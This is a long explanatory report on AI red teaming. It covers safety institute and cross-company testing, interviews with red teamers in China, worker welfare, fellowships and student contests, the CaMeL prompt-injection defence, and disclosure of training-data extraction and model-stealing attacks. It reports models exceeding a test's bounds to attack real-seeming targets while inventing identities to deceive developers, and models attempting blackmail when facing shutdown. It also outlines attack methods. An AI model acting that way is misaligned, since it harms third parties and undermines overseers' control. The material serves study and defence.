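The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. Its separate alignment tests show why outside work is useful, because they used a different scenario and found attacks where OpenAI's own test with the planted answers had found none. The institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise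 and attacked targets such as open-source software projects, sometimes inventing identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly, the number fell to 2 in 500. No real system was involved, and Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. The models were already public, and the companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company published its findings that August.

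OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following developers' instructions over conflicting ones from users, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to provoke mistakes, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often and made more errors. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 was at least somewhat too ready to agree with users. Both companies' models all tried blackmail at least sometimes in artificial scenarios where they were about to be shut down.

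Unlike most outside testers, a rival has large collections of unpublished tests, staff who have seen the same faults in their own models, and enough computing power to run everything many times. It also does not need the other company's fees. But neither company saw the other's unreleased models, training data or internal workings, so the exercise could not influence a launch. Tests a company developed on its own models may also suit those models better, and both companies warned against reading the results as an exact comparison.

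They later came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (September 2026). *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarises the terms. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for flaws and dangers. The agreement again covered only models already on the market, and each side promised not to keep the other's data.

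The companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors that relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting. Ehsan suggests some obstacles. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. The promise not to keep data would have partly addressed that concern, but not legal liability, because a company that receives a written warning from a rival and sells the model anyway has created evidence against itself. Elon Musk, who had proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in such a case would be enormous. He presumably meant this as a reason to take the warnings seriously, but a cautious lawyer could equally treat it as a reason not to sign the deal.

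## Red teamers in China: 17 interviews about the daily work

Almost all public information about the red teams at Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the companies or from a few well-known researchers. Ordinary red teamers seldom describe their work, often because non-disclosure agreements prevent it. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that few researchers, if any, had studied red teaming itself. Their group included two people who run this kind of testing, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft and Lama Ahmad of OpenAI.

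Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems or work closely with those who do. Many belong to small, junior teams that start work when a product is nearly finished, and some have bosses who would prefer they found fewer problems.

### Who took part

Ren and colleagues at Syracuse University in the United States recruited interviewees through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to introduce others. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions. The 15 interviews in the main study lasted from 26 to 102 minutes, with an average of 46.

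Six of the 15 interviewees worked at technology companies, two at firms that test other organisations' systems, two on government projects, and five as university researchers. Their average age was 26, and only two were women. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and nobody had more than four years. Their teams ranged from 4 to 50 people, but most had 10 or fewer.

The company staff tested AI for online shopping, fashion, school lessons and psychological therapy, among other uses. Some did this alongside another role. One man was an engineer on a therapy app and also red-teamed it.

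### Attack and defence in one job

A tester at one technology company starts his day by reading about new AI tools and threats. He then plans tests with colleagues, sets up a test environment, simulates attacks, and sends other departments a report with suggested improvements. A woman who works on a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up has a similar routine. Her team decides each day who will attack which part, then works out where the faults are and how to fix them. Both people therefore do red-team and blue-team work.

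Ren and colleagues attribute this to limited resources, pressure to be efficient and the need to keep adapting to new AI systems. A tester who knows the software can suggest a better repair, but the arrangement could also tempt people to look for the faults they know how to fix.

The red teamers did most of their attacks manually. Eleven of the 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One contractor's team wanted to flood a model with convincing misinformation but had few good false stories, so he used ChatGPT to rewrite each one in several versions. The interviewees' general distrust of automation may already be out of date, given how well Anthropic's automated attacker did against human competitors in 2026.

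### Company and university testers

One man worked for a large social media platform, where an AI system writes comments under users' posts. His manager divided a list of banned keywords among him and three colleagues, and their job was to make sure the system did not use those words. He said their meetings covered only the assigned keywords and that they had no broader goal to discuss.

A list like this is reasonable for checking compliance with a rule about banned words, but it is poor at finding harm in general, because a comment can mock a bereaved user without using any word on the list.

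The university researchers had more freedom to choose their aims and methods. One of them used optimisation algorithms to calculate attacks on models whose internal workings he could see. He was also interested in constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, because developers can quickly change the principles to suit new laws or users with different values. Two others said that academic red teamers often report their findings directly to regulators. Ren and colleagues found that companies largely avoid this.

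University researchers can be frank more easily because they have no product to launch. But for one outside expert with a university affiliation, freedom depended more on who had set the task than on who employed him. He tested a chatbot that a government body had developed, and he too received a list of sensitive terms. It contained four to five thousand terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion.

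### Why red teams start late

Eleven interviewees said red teaming came after the developers had built the software, and four said it came just before public release. The timing is partly practical, since nobody can attack a finished product before it exists. But companies also tended to treat red teaming as a final safety check. A serious finding at that stage may mean rebuilding something they have already paid for, and Ren and colleagues call the companies' reaction to such findings organisational resistance.

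The most striking example comes from a 22-year-old contractor whose team tested weather-prediction software. The team made the system produce fake weather disasters and added entertaining touches. At first the leaders were pleased and thought the results might help promote the product on social media. The team also found a back door and used it to pause weather sensors linked to the AI system. The leaders eventually became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the contractor said. His team disabled the monitoring features that its attacks needed, but the defenders could not repair the underlying flaw.

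It is not clear whether these leaders were the contractor's own bosses or his client's. They may have had a good reason to stop people from interfering with the weather sensors, if the sensors were in real use. But another contractor told a similar story. On the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. He also described a government project in which six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team, and a red team like that would find it hard to insist on a redesign even if its boss were supportive.

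The tester of the virtual fitting app could point to Apple's App Store requirements, which the company could not negotiate. Early results fell short of them. This put the team under a lot of pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are easier to make and developers are more open to criticism. Google DeepMind's Agentic Red Team already works this way. Late tests would still be needed, because some flaws appear only when the model, the software and the users interact.

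### Inertia and mediocrity

Organisational inertia means that a red team finds little because of how the organisation directs it, whether or not the system is safe. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and fall into the defenders' traps. He was a university researcher, so he may not have been describing his own workplace.

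The expert who tested the government chatbot said a manager told the testers to use their imaginations and avoid attacks already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those. A tester could have checked this by trying them. When Google DeepMind replayed old attacks on Gemini 2.5, some still worked.

Relying on experts can cause a similar problem. The makers of the therapy app asked psychologists for advice, but the standard clinical questionnaires confused or annoyed users when an AI system sent them, so the company had to shorten them. Ren and colleagues conclude that red teams need to study users directly, including malicious ones. Interviewees gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. One said teenagers, while another said only the platform's customers.

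Organisational mediocrity, which the researchers spell "mediocracy", means fixing only the worst problems, to keep regulators away. An engineer at an online shopping company said that her company would aim to be "the second least" compliant in the industry. In her view, regulators would probably punish only the worst offender, and the safest company would spoil its product for customers. A red team at such a company could do excellent work and still have most of its findings ignored.

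The therapy app's makers behaved better. When a user helping to test the app showed signs of distress, the company offered to talk in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

### How much the interviews can show

These accounts explain how an organisation can weaken its red team without abolishing it, but not how often this happens. The sample is small, young and mostly male, and interviewees recruited through referrals may share an employer or a grievance. The first two both belonged to eight-person teams that tested for racial and religious bias, and may well have been colleagues. Several of the best examples rely on one person's memory, with no reply from the managers involved.

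Few of the interviewees seem to have worked for developers of leading models. Most of the company staff tested particular applications, such as a fashion app, so their accounts reveal little about how a large AI laboratory decides whether to release a model. The study also has no comparison group in another country. The government's list of sensitive terms clearly reflects Chinese rules on online content, but testers elsewhere also face pressure before a launch, as OpenAI's testers told the Financial Times.

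### Contractors and crowd workers elsewhere

The Chinese contractors are part of a much larger workforce, which Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* as a mixture of employees, outside experts, crowd workers and volunteers. All four researchers work at Microsoft, but their essay uses no internal information and reports no new data. They note that employees have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task. They also say companies are moving the work to outside suppliers, often overseas, which makes it harder to identify and protect the workers. Anthropic, which now advertises specialist posts at $320,000 or more, once recruited several hundred untrained crowd workers to make its chatbot misbehave.

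In a recent example, hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI about suicide, drugs and sex, and recorded the answers in spreadsheets, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which relays a WIRED investigation. Covalen, an outsourcing firm with offices in Dublin, managed the project. The companies that make the chatbots did not know about it, and Meta called it routine safety work.

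The project was still active in late April 2026. That month, Covalen told its staff that about 720 of them might lose their jobs, according to RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*. Meta had announced in March that it planned to use more AI and rely less on outside suppliers for content moderation. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, reports that Covalen's workers had gone on strike in January for union recognition and better pay. People in this position seem unlikely to tell a client that its product should not launch.

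Public figures on pay mostly concern data labellers, who mark or write training examples for models and sometimes attack the models too. Anthropic told AFP that its suppliers must pay labellers at least $16 an hour. Full-time work at that rate pays about $33,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the lowest salary in Anthropic's red-team job advertisements. OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules for its subcontractors on fair pay and safety at work.

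People who find work through online platforms can be worse off than an outsourcing firm's employees. According to SOMO, clients pay them by the task, and only if the client approves the result. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that their pay falls when they work overtime. It draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and competing platforms, nearly all of whom helped to train language models, for example by writing prompts or judging answers.

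### Disturbing material and mental health

Most of the companies in the Chinese study offered no formal psychological support. The contractor who tested the weather software said that he and his colleagues had to look after their own mental health. The engineer at the shopping company said that checking AI-generated pornography gradually became women's work. Men who complained of its effects moved to other tasks or left, and managers thought women were more likely to stay. This is one woman's account of one workplace, but it shows how a company can shift the harm to other staff and believe it has solved the problem.

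Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming carries a risk that content moderation does not, because a red teamer plays the abuser or the racist and helps create the material, while a moderator looks at material other people made. Red teamers in earlier research reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (the distress of having acted against one's own moral code). A former Covalen worker told the Irish Examiner that people who train AI to recognise child abuse must "think like a predator" (*AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*).

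Knowing that nobody is on the other end of the conversation may not fully protect red teamers from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, which is closer to most red teaming.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects directly in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. The participants completed psychological questionnaires before and after spending 45 minutes trying to make chatbots repeat this prejudice. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

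Distress and negative feelings rose sharply, and participants came to think that others viewed their group less favourably. Their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future would go badly. Yet 14 wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting people like themselves. This supports a suggestion from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that red teaming may give workers more control than moderation does.

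The study had no comparison group and measured no long-term effects. But Kim and colleagues took precautions that few contractors can expect. They excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched for distress, provided a meditation break, and let anyone stop early with full pay ($38 for a session of two to two and a half hours). If less than an hour of attacks could upset people under those conditions, months of such work without support would probably be worse.

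*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) surveyed data workers and content moderators about the problems they faced. Of the 63 who answered, about 86% reported high emotional stress, 83% feared reprisals for speaking up, and 75% lacked psychological support. These figures may not apply to red teamers.

In the United States, contractors who helped train AI models filed a proposed class action in January 2025 against Scale AI, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem. They say the companies did not accurately warn them how disturbing the material would be (Morgante 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). They allege psychological injuries including depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and moral injury (Workforce Bulletin, *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*).

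A common precaution is to warn workers and let them decline upsetting tasks. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of crowd workers who handle harmful material, found two weaknesses in this approach. Some workers learn what upsets them only after seeing it. One viewed a violent fight before realising that they never wanted such a task again. Other workers accept any task because they need the money.

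Gillespie and colleagues point out that workers with strict targets or insecure jobs may not feel able to use counselling, so a company should not assume its team is healthy because nobody uses the counsellor. Automated attacks could reduce people's exposure to harmful content, but somebody still has to read the worst answers. Gillespie and colleagues fear that companies will spend less on supporting these people once there are fewer of them.

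## Fellowships, internships and university contests

Students and early-career researchers can enter company red teaming on much better terms than contractors at outsourcing firms, who write abusive prompts for chatbots. Some spend four months as fellows at Anthropic, some write papers with Google's researchers during their doctorates, and others join university teams that Amazon pays to attack or defend coding models. The three routes differ most in what newcomers can attack and who has to approve what they publish.

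### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic began its fellowship programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work full-time for six months from March 2025. It mainly wanted mid-career technical people who hoped to move into AI safety. Each fellow was supposed to finish as first or joint first author of a research paper. The fellows were not Anthropic employees.

The programme now lasts four months and takes several cohorts a year. Fellows in the United States receive $3,850 a week, or just over $65,000 in total (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*). At that rate, a full year would pay about $200,000, well below Anthropic's advertised red-team salaries, which start at $320,000. Anthropic also pays about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, nearly as much as the stipend.

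Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Constellation, Anthropic's recruiting partner, manages the applications and runs the workspace in Berkeley, California. Fellows must be fluent in the programming language Python, but they don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine-learning experience. They also need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for them. This requirement excludes many capable students. In September 2026, USC Viterbi's *apply today anthropic fellows program* (2026), a notice from the engineering school's careers office, recommended the programme especially to students graduating that December. The programme therefore now reaches much younger people than the pilot was meant for.

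Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with a mentor. The fellowship programme has a separate security track, and Anthropic's May 2026 advertisement lists Nicholas Carlini and the Frontier Red Team's Keane Lucas among the track's possible mentors. Anthropic had earlier listed Logan Graham, who heads that team, as a possible mentor for safety fellows. Applicants to the security track have an advantage if they have worked as penetration testers, reported software flaws or earned bug bounties (payments for such reports).

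Fellows have done some of the red team's best-known work. Two of them, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, carried out its study of flaws in smart contracts, with Carlini and Alwin Peng as mentors. Another fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples, which Anthropic describes as a key component of the level 3 protections it uses for its more dangerous models. Other fellows put 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When a model faced replacement, or its goals conflicted with the company's, it sometimes resorted to blackmail.

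Much of the security track is about protecting other people's systems. In its advertisement for fellows starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic wanted researchers who would "accelerate defensive use of AI to secure code and infrastructure". A fellow could do this useful work well without looking for weaknesses in Claude.

Fellows mostly work with open-source models and with models available to any customer through a public interface. They can examine the internals of an open model, but they will usually have only a paying customer's access to Claude. The team that failed Anthropic's auditing exercise had the same kind of access.

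Anthropic offers better terms to some other temporary recruits. In October 2026 it advertised a four-month post, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, for experts in subjects such as philosophy, economics and law. The post comes with at least $100,000 and access to Anthropic's frontier models and internal evaluation tools. That autumn Anthropic also opened a residency for professors, company founders and senior engineers, who work with frontier models for six weeks to six months and are paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic evidently can give short-term visitors more access, so the limits on ordinary fellows are at least partly a choice.

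Using public models makes publication easier because a paper about them contains fewer company secrets. Anthropic tells fellows to aim for a public output such as a paper, but it doesn't explain in its advertisements who approves the text or what happens if a fellow and a mentor disagree about whether a flaw is too dangerous to describe.

### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic has described the programme's results in three different ways during 2026.

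| Anthropic's statement | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| For applications due in January | Over 80% in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| May | Over 80% in one earlier cohort produced papers | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
| Autumn | Over 65% of all fellows have published | Over 35% from past cohorts joined |

The percentages are hard to compare because an offer may not lead to a hire, and "produced" is a looser test than "published". Rumage attributes the 80% figure to the first cohort. The drop to 65% does not necessarily mean later fellows were less productive, since the most recent ones have had less time to publish.

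If the pilot took the 10 to 15 people it planned for, 40% of them would be four to six people, so one fellow's decision would have changed the rate by seven to ten percentage points. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each cohort, but it says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. If 35% of 200 fellows joined, the programme has supplied about 70 employees. The true number is probably lower, because the 35% covers only past cohorts, while the 200 includes current fellows. If 50 of the 200 were still in the programme, for example, the number would be about 53.

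Even 53 new employees is more than three times the number the Frontier Red Team had in late 2025. They went into safety work across the company, and Anthropic does not say how many of them attack models. Still, the program, which looked like a small experiment in early 2025, is now one of the main ways to join the company's safety teams.

Anthropic's fellowship program has also expanded beyond safety. By May 2026 it offered five tracks: safety, security, economics and society, reinforcement learning, and the performance of machine learning systems. Constellation supports the fellows who work on safety and security, while Anthropic supports those on what it calls "capabilities-focused projects", which are meant to make models more powerful. A future rise in the total number of fellows may therefore not mean that more people are looking for flaws.

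Company researchers also mentor newcomers through MATS, an AI safety training programme that the companies do not run. Nicholas Carlini's MATS profile places him in the programme's Anthropic stream and includes red-teaming and deception by models among his topics, although the biography on the same page still calls him a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Mentors who help choose a trainee's topic will probably be influenced by their employer's interests.

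### A doctoral student's defence at Google

Edoardo Debenedetti was a doctoral student at ETH Zurich when he led *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) as a student researcher at Google. The paper introduces CaMeL, a defence for AI agents that read untrusted material.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send an invoice to the accountant, whose address is in an earlier message. An ordinary assistant processes the request and the message together, so it can mistake a hostile line in the message for an instruction. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes out the steps: find the message, get the address, attach the invoice, send it. The second reads the message and picks out the address, but has no tools and so cannot send anything. Ordinary software carries out the steps and tracks where each piece of data came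 from. If an attacker has planted a false address, the software can trace it to an untrusted message and block the email or require the user's approval first.

Google's training makes Gemini 2.5 less likely to follow a hostile instruction. CaMeL is designed on the assumption that the second model will sometimes follow one, and it limits what can happen when it does.

Schmidt Sciences, which helped to fund the work, says in *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that the defence stopped all known prompt injection attacks and that the assistant could still do most of its intended tasks. Elsewhere the same account says "nearly all known exploits", which is the safer claim. Some useful tasks no longer worked, and a company would have to decide how many it could give up. The design also cannot stop the assistant from repeating a hostile email's lie when it summarises the email.

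In an independent commentary, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years of discussing prompt injection, and that the CaMeL paper finally broke the pattern. The work was a partnership between Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, but Willison introduced the paper as Google DeepMind's, while Schmidt Sciences credits it to Florian Tramèr, Debenedetti's supervisor at ETH Zurich, and unnamed collaborators, without mentioning Google.

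Debenedetti had already built AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, with Tramèr and others in 2024. Tramèr provided academic supervision and a grant from Schmidt Sciences that paid for researchers' time and computing. The other eight authors listed on Debenedetti's website came from Google and DeepMind, which could offer a student more people who attack AI products professionally than most universities could. They included Carlini; Daniel Fabian, who runs Google's red teams; and Jamie Hayes and Chongyang Shi, who led the attacks on Gemini.

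Debenedetti had written at least two papers with Carlini before this one, so Google's researchers already knew his work, an advantage that an open application does not give. Neither he nor Schmidt Sciences reports what Google paid him, which internal systems he could use, or what Google required before publication. The paper's subject probably made it easier to publish, because CaMeL is software around a model and explaining it does not reveal how Google trained Gemini. The researchers also released code.

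Eight of the authors worked for Google, so the paper presumably had to pass the company's internal review. It came out in March 2025, the same month Carlini complained about how hard such approval had become to get. But a paper presenting a promising defence is easy for a company to approve, so its publication is little evidence of how Google would have treated a student who found an attack with no fix.

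Debenedetti is finishing his doctorate and works as a research scientist at a firm called the AI Sequrity Company. Carlini went to Anthropic, Tramèr stayed at ETH Zurich, and Fabian was still writing about Google's red team in 2026. After the project, Debenedetti, Tramèr and Fabian joined 11 others in writing a June 2025 paper on safer designs for agents. This case shows that a student's experience can end up benefiting a different company, but it does not show how often Google hires its student researchers.

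### Amazon's Nova AI Challenge

Amazon pays university teams to compete against each other. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), a paper from Amazon's artificial general intelligence group, describes the first contest, in which five teams built automated attackers and five built coding assistants meant to be safe. The attackers then held long conversations with the assistants.

An attack succeeded if the assistant helped write malicious code or wrote code with a security flaw. Under that year's rules, Amazon ranked defenders by how often they withstood attacks, averaged over all attackers. An assistant that refused every request would have won easily, so each one first had to pass a usefulness test. Attackers received credit for both their success rate and the variety of their techniques, because otherwise a team could have found one trick and repeated it.

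The final of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge took place in Santa Clara, California, in June 2025. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* names the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as the winning defender and Purdue University as the winning attacker. The runners-up were the Czech Technical University in Prague (defender) and Universidade Nova de Lisboa (attacker). The Lisbon team had eight members, including two doctoral students from a partnership with Carnegie Mellon, according to CMU Portugal's *Team RedTWIZ Wins 2nd Place in Global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*.

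SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025) reports that the Illinois team built its assistant from a custom 8-billion-parameter model that Amazon supplied. The attackers were therefore testing other students' work. Their results provide some evidence about which attacks and defences are effective, but don't show how well Amazon's commercial products would have resisted attack.

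#### Money and ownership

Amazon chooses up to ten teams. In its *Call for Proposals* for 2026, it promised that a panel of its scientists and security experts would review the applications. The 2026 rules dropped the first criterion published in 2025, a proposal's potential scientific contribution to the field, and kept the other three: technical merit, novelty and the team's ability to carry out its plan.

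Each selected team's university receives $250,000, meant to support two full-time students and pay one month of a faculty adviser's salary. The university may take up to 35% for administration, which would leave as little as $162,500. Ten grants total $2.5 million, and the 2026 prizes add $700,000. Stipends and computing for two Anthropic fellows also cost about $250,000, but for half as long.

In 2026, the winning attack team and the winning defense team each get $250,000 to divide equally among their members, so each member of a team of eight would receive $31,250 before tax. The runners-up on each side get $100,000. Faculty advisers get no share.

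Microsoft's gifts to university labs require no deliverables, but Amazon attaches many conditions to its contest funding. It pays teams in instalments that depend on their staying in the contest, and it can ask for progress reports and demonstrations at any time. Teams own the systems they build, except for any Amazon material in them. But Amazon receives a permanent, free licence to use and sell whatever they develop, and can demand the source code and data. It also owns everything the systems generate during the contest.

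Every team has to write a technical article with enough detail for other researchers to repeat the work, but without Amazon's confidential information. Amazon publishes the article, which is a better guarantee of publication than Anthropic or Google gives. For any other paper, the team needs Amazon's written approval before submitting it, has to send Amazon the text at least two weeks before the deadline, and must make whatever changes Amazon requests to protect "confidential or other sensitive information". Amazon does not define "sensitive" in that clause, so a broad reading could cover an embarrassing finding about a model that Amazon supplied.

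#### The 2026 contest

For the second contest, Amazon gave teams a harder and more realistic problem. The assistants now modify whole web applications over many exchanges with a user. Defenders also build bots that imitate malicious users and try to get rival assistants to introduce flaws. Attackers have to build bots that imitate ordinary customers, as well as automated systems that search the finished applications for weaknesses.

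This arrangement is closer to how flaws reach real software, where a well-meaning programmer accepts insecure code. It also makes it harder to treat a ranking as a measure of attacking skill, because an attacking team's score depends partly on how well its imitation customers behave. In the final, expert judges themselves use the assistants and attack the finished applications.

The students also have much better access to Amazon's technology, and can customise its Nova models through a service called Nova Forge. In the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*, Xiangyu Zhang, a professor at Purdue, called this level of access "significant" for a university team and said it allowed experiments that would be difficult on an academic budget.

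Amazon selected ten teams from five countries for the Nova AI Challenge, according to CIIRC CTU, the Czech institute whose team returned for the second year. The teams met in Seattle in early February 2026 and had six more tournament rounds between March and August, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Amazon scheduled the final for September and the announcement of the winners for October.

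A statement in Penn State's article describes the contest as a "training ground" for future researchers and practitioners in AI and cybersecurity. That is probably right, but Amazon's rules and announcements give no figures on what participants do afterwards. Amazon watches the students attack coding assistants for eight months, so it clearly knows which of them it would like to interview.

### Access, publication and the hope of a job

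Fellows who attack public models can usually publish what they find, and other researchers can check it. But they cannot test a model before its launch, search Claude's training data or find out which warnings the company ignored. Amazon's contestants see more non-public material, and in return their papers go through a stricter review. Google's student had colleagues who knew the company's weaknesses well, but outsiders do not know how much of that knowledge he could use or publish.

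A fellow who hopes for a job at Anthropic might avoid a project that would annoy the people who do the hiring. Anthropic lists interest in a full-time role there as a sign that someone may be a good fit for the fellowship, and a mentor's opinion of a fellow presumably affects whether it offers them a job.

The prospect of a job may encourage fellows to look for technical attacks rather than deter them. Security teams like to hire people who have broken something difficult, and Anthropic counts reported flaws and bug bounties in an applicant's favour. A clever new attack on Claude might be the best job application for a fellow on the security track. Fellows seem more likely to feel pressure to avoid questions that have no engineering fix, such as whether the company should have released a model or whether its safety policy is too weak. Those questions also make poor four-month projects, so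 their absence from the list of fellows' papers would not prove that fellows were afraid to ask them.

The fellows' study of blackmail is weak evidence that fellows can publish unflattering results, because it covered models from several companies and so did not reflect badly on Anthropic alone. Mentors propose the projects, so a paper's topic often reflects what Anthropic wanted to know before the fellow arrived.

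No published study appears to have tested whether the hope of a job changes what people in these three programmes attack. Hiring rates can't settle the question, because fellows who studied Claude's weaknesses might receive fewer offers for another reason, such as having less experience. A better test would compare how often applicants who narrowly won a place and those who narrowly missed one later criticised Anthropic's models and policies. Anthropic and Constellation have the application records needed for this. Amazon could also help by publishing how many papers its reviewers have changed or refused.

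## How flaws found in AI models are disclosed

Outside researchers who find an unfixed flaw in a commercial AI model have to decide whom to tell and when to publish. Researchers faced these decisions with two attacks from 2023 and 2024, which mainly targeted OpenAI. In both cases, most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and most of the others worked at universities.

### Training data from ChatGPT

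In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to repeat text it had memorised during training. Seven of the ten researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and three of those seven also had university posts. The other three were at Cornell, the University of California, Berkeley, and ETH Zurich.

All large language models memorise some of their training data, which can include personal details. ChatGPT seemed to reveal almost none of it under the usual attacks, because OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant. Researchers found an unusual kind of request that made it drop this behaviour and produce long stretches of internet text. They searched about nine terabytes of public web data for exact matches to this output. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples with $200 worth of queries and estimated that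 a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. One answer contained a real email address and phone number.

The team gives the dates in a blog post, *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*. Milad Nasr noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper. The researchers realised what it meant on 31 July, sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. In early August, other people posted about the same behaviour online without realising that the text was training data.

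OpenAI made no public statement at first, according to CPO Magazine, but it began blocking the kind of request the researchers had used. In January 2024, Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, discovered that a small variation still worked on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) write in *Bye Bye Bye* that Dropbox reported this on 24 January and that OpenAI asked for 90 days. OpenAI had extended its filter by 29 January, and it let Dropbox publish in March, before the 90 days ended.

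### One layer of a commercial model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted part of the model itself. Nine of the 14 researchers were at Google DeepMind, two at ETH Zurich, and one each at the University of Washington, McGill University and OpenAI. Eric Wallace, the OpenAI researcher, had worked on the ChatGPT attack while at Berkeley.

To choose its next word, a language model calculates a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. OpenAI and Google let customers see or adjust some of these scores. The scores come from the model's final layer, so researchers could work out what that layer contained by collecting enough of them. For less than $20, they recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, except for a mathematical transformation that no attack of this kind can undo. For two versions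 of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the model's width, which OpenAI had kept secret. This cost about $200 for one and $800 for the other.

The researchers extracted only one layer, which is a small part of a model, and saw no obvious way to extract the next. But many specialists, including some of the team, had assumed that nobody could extract any exact information from a large commercial model.

The team had the idea in 2020 and realised in October 2023 that it would work on current products, according to its blog post of the same name (2024). It built a working attack in November and notified the vulnerable companies in December. Google changed its service after the usual 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out that month. Both companies restricted the combined use of two settings, which makes the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never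 offered one of those settings, so its models were not vulnerable.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission for the attack in advance, confirmed the results and asked them not to publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models. They agreed, deleted the data they had extracted, and published the widths of three older models that OpenAI had since discontinued. Those three and the two GPT-3.5 models were the only commercial models the team had permission to attack. As a result, the paper, written mostly by Google employees, contains measurements of OpenAI's models but not of Google's PaLM-2, which was also vulnerable.

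### Why the usual rules fit AI badly

Coordinated disclosure comes from ordinary software, where the owner can usually fix a flawed program and send the fix to customers. The researcher warns the owner privately and sets a deadline for publishing the flaw, which discourages the owner from ignoring the warning.

Some flaws in AI models have no simple fix. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between an exploit, which is a particular attack, and the vulnerability that makes it possible. OpenAI could block the exploit with a filter, but the vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised its training data and could be pushed into revealing it. Removing the vulnerability might mean training a new model. OpenAI added a filter during the 90-day disclosure period, and Dropbox got around it about six weeks later. The filter was better than nothing, but users could easily have thought it had solved the problem.

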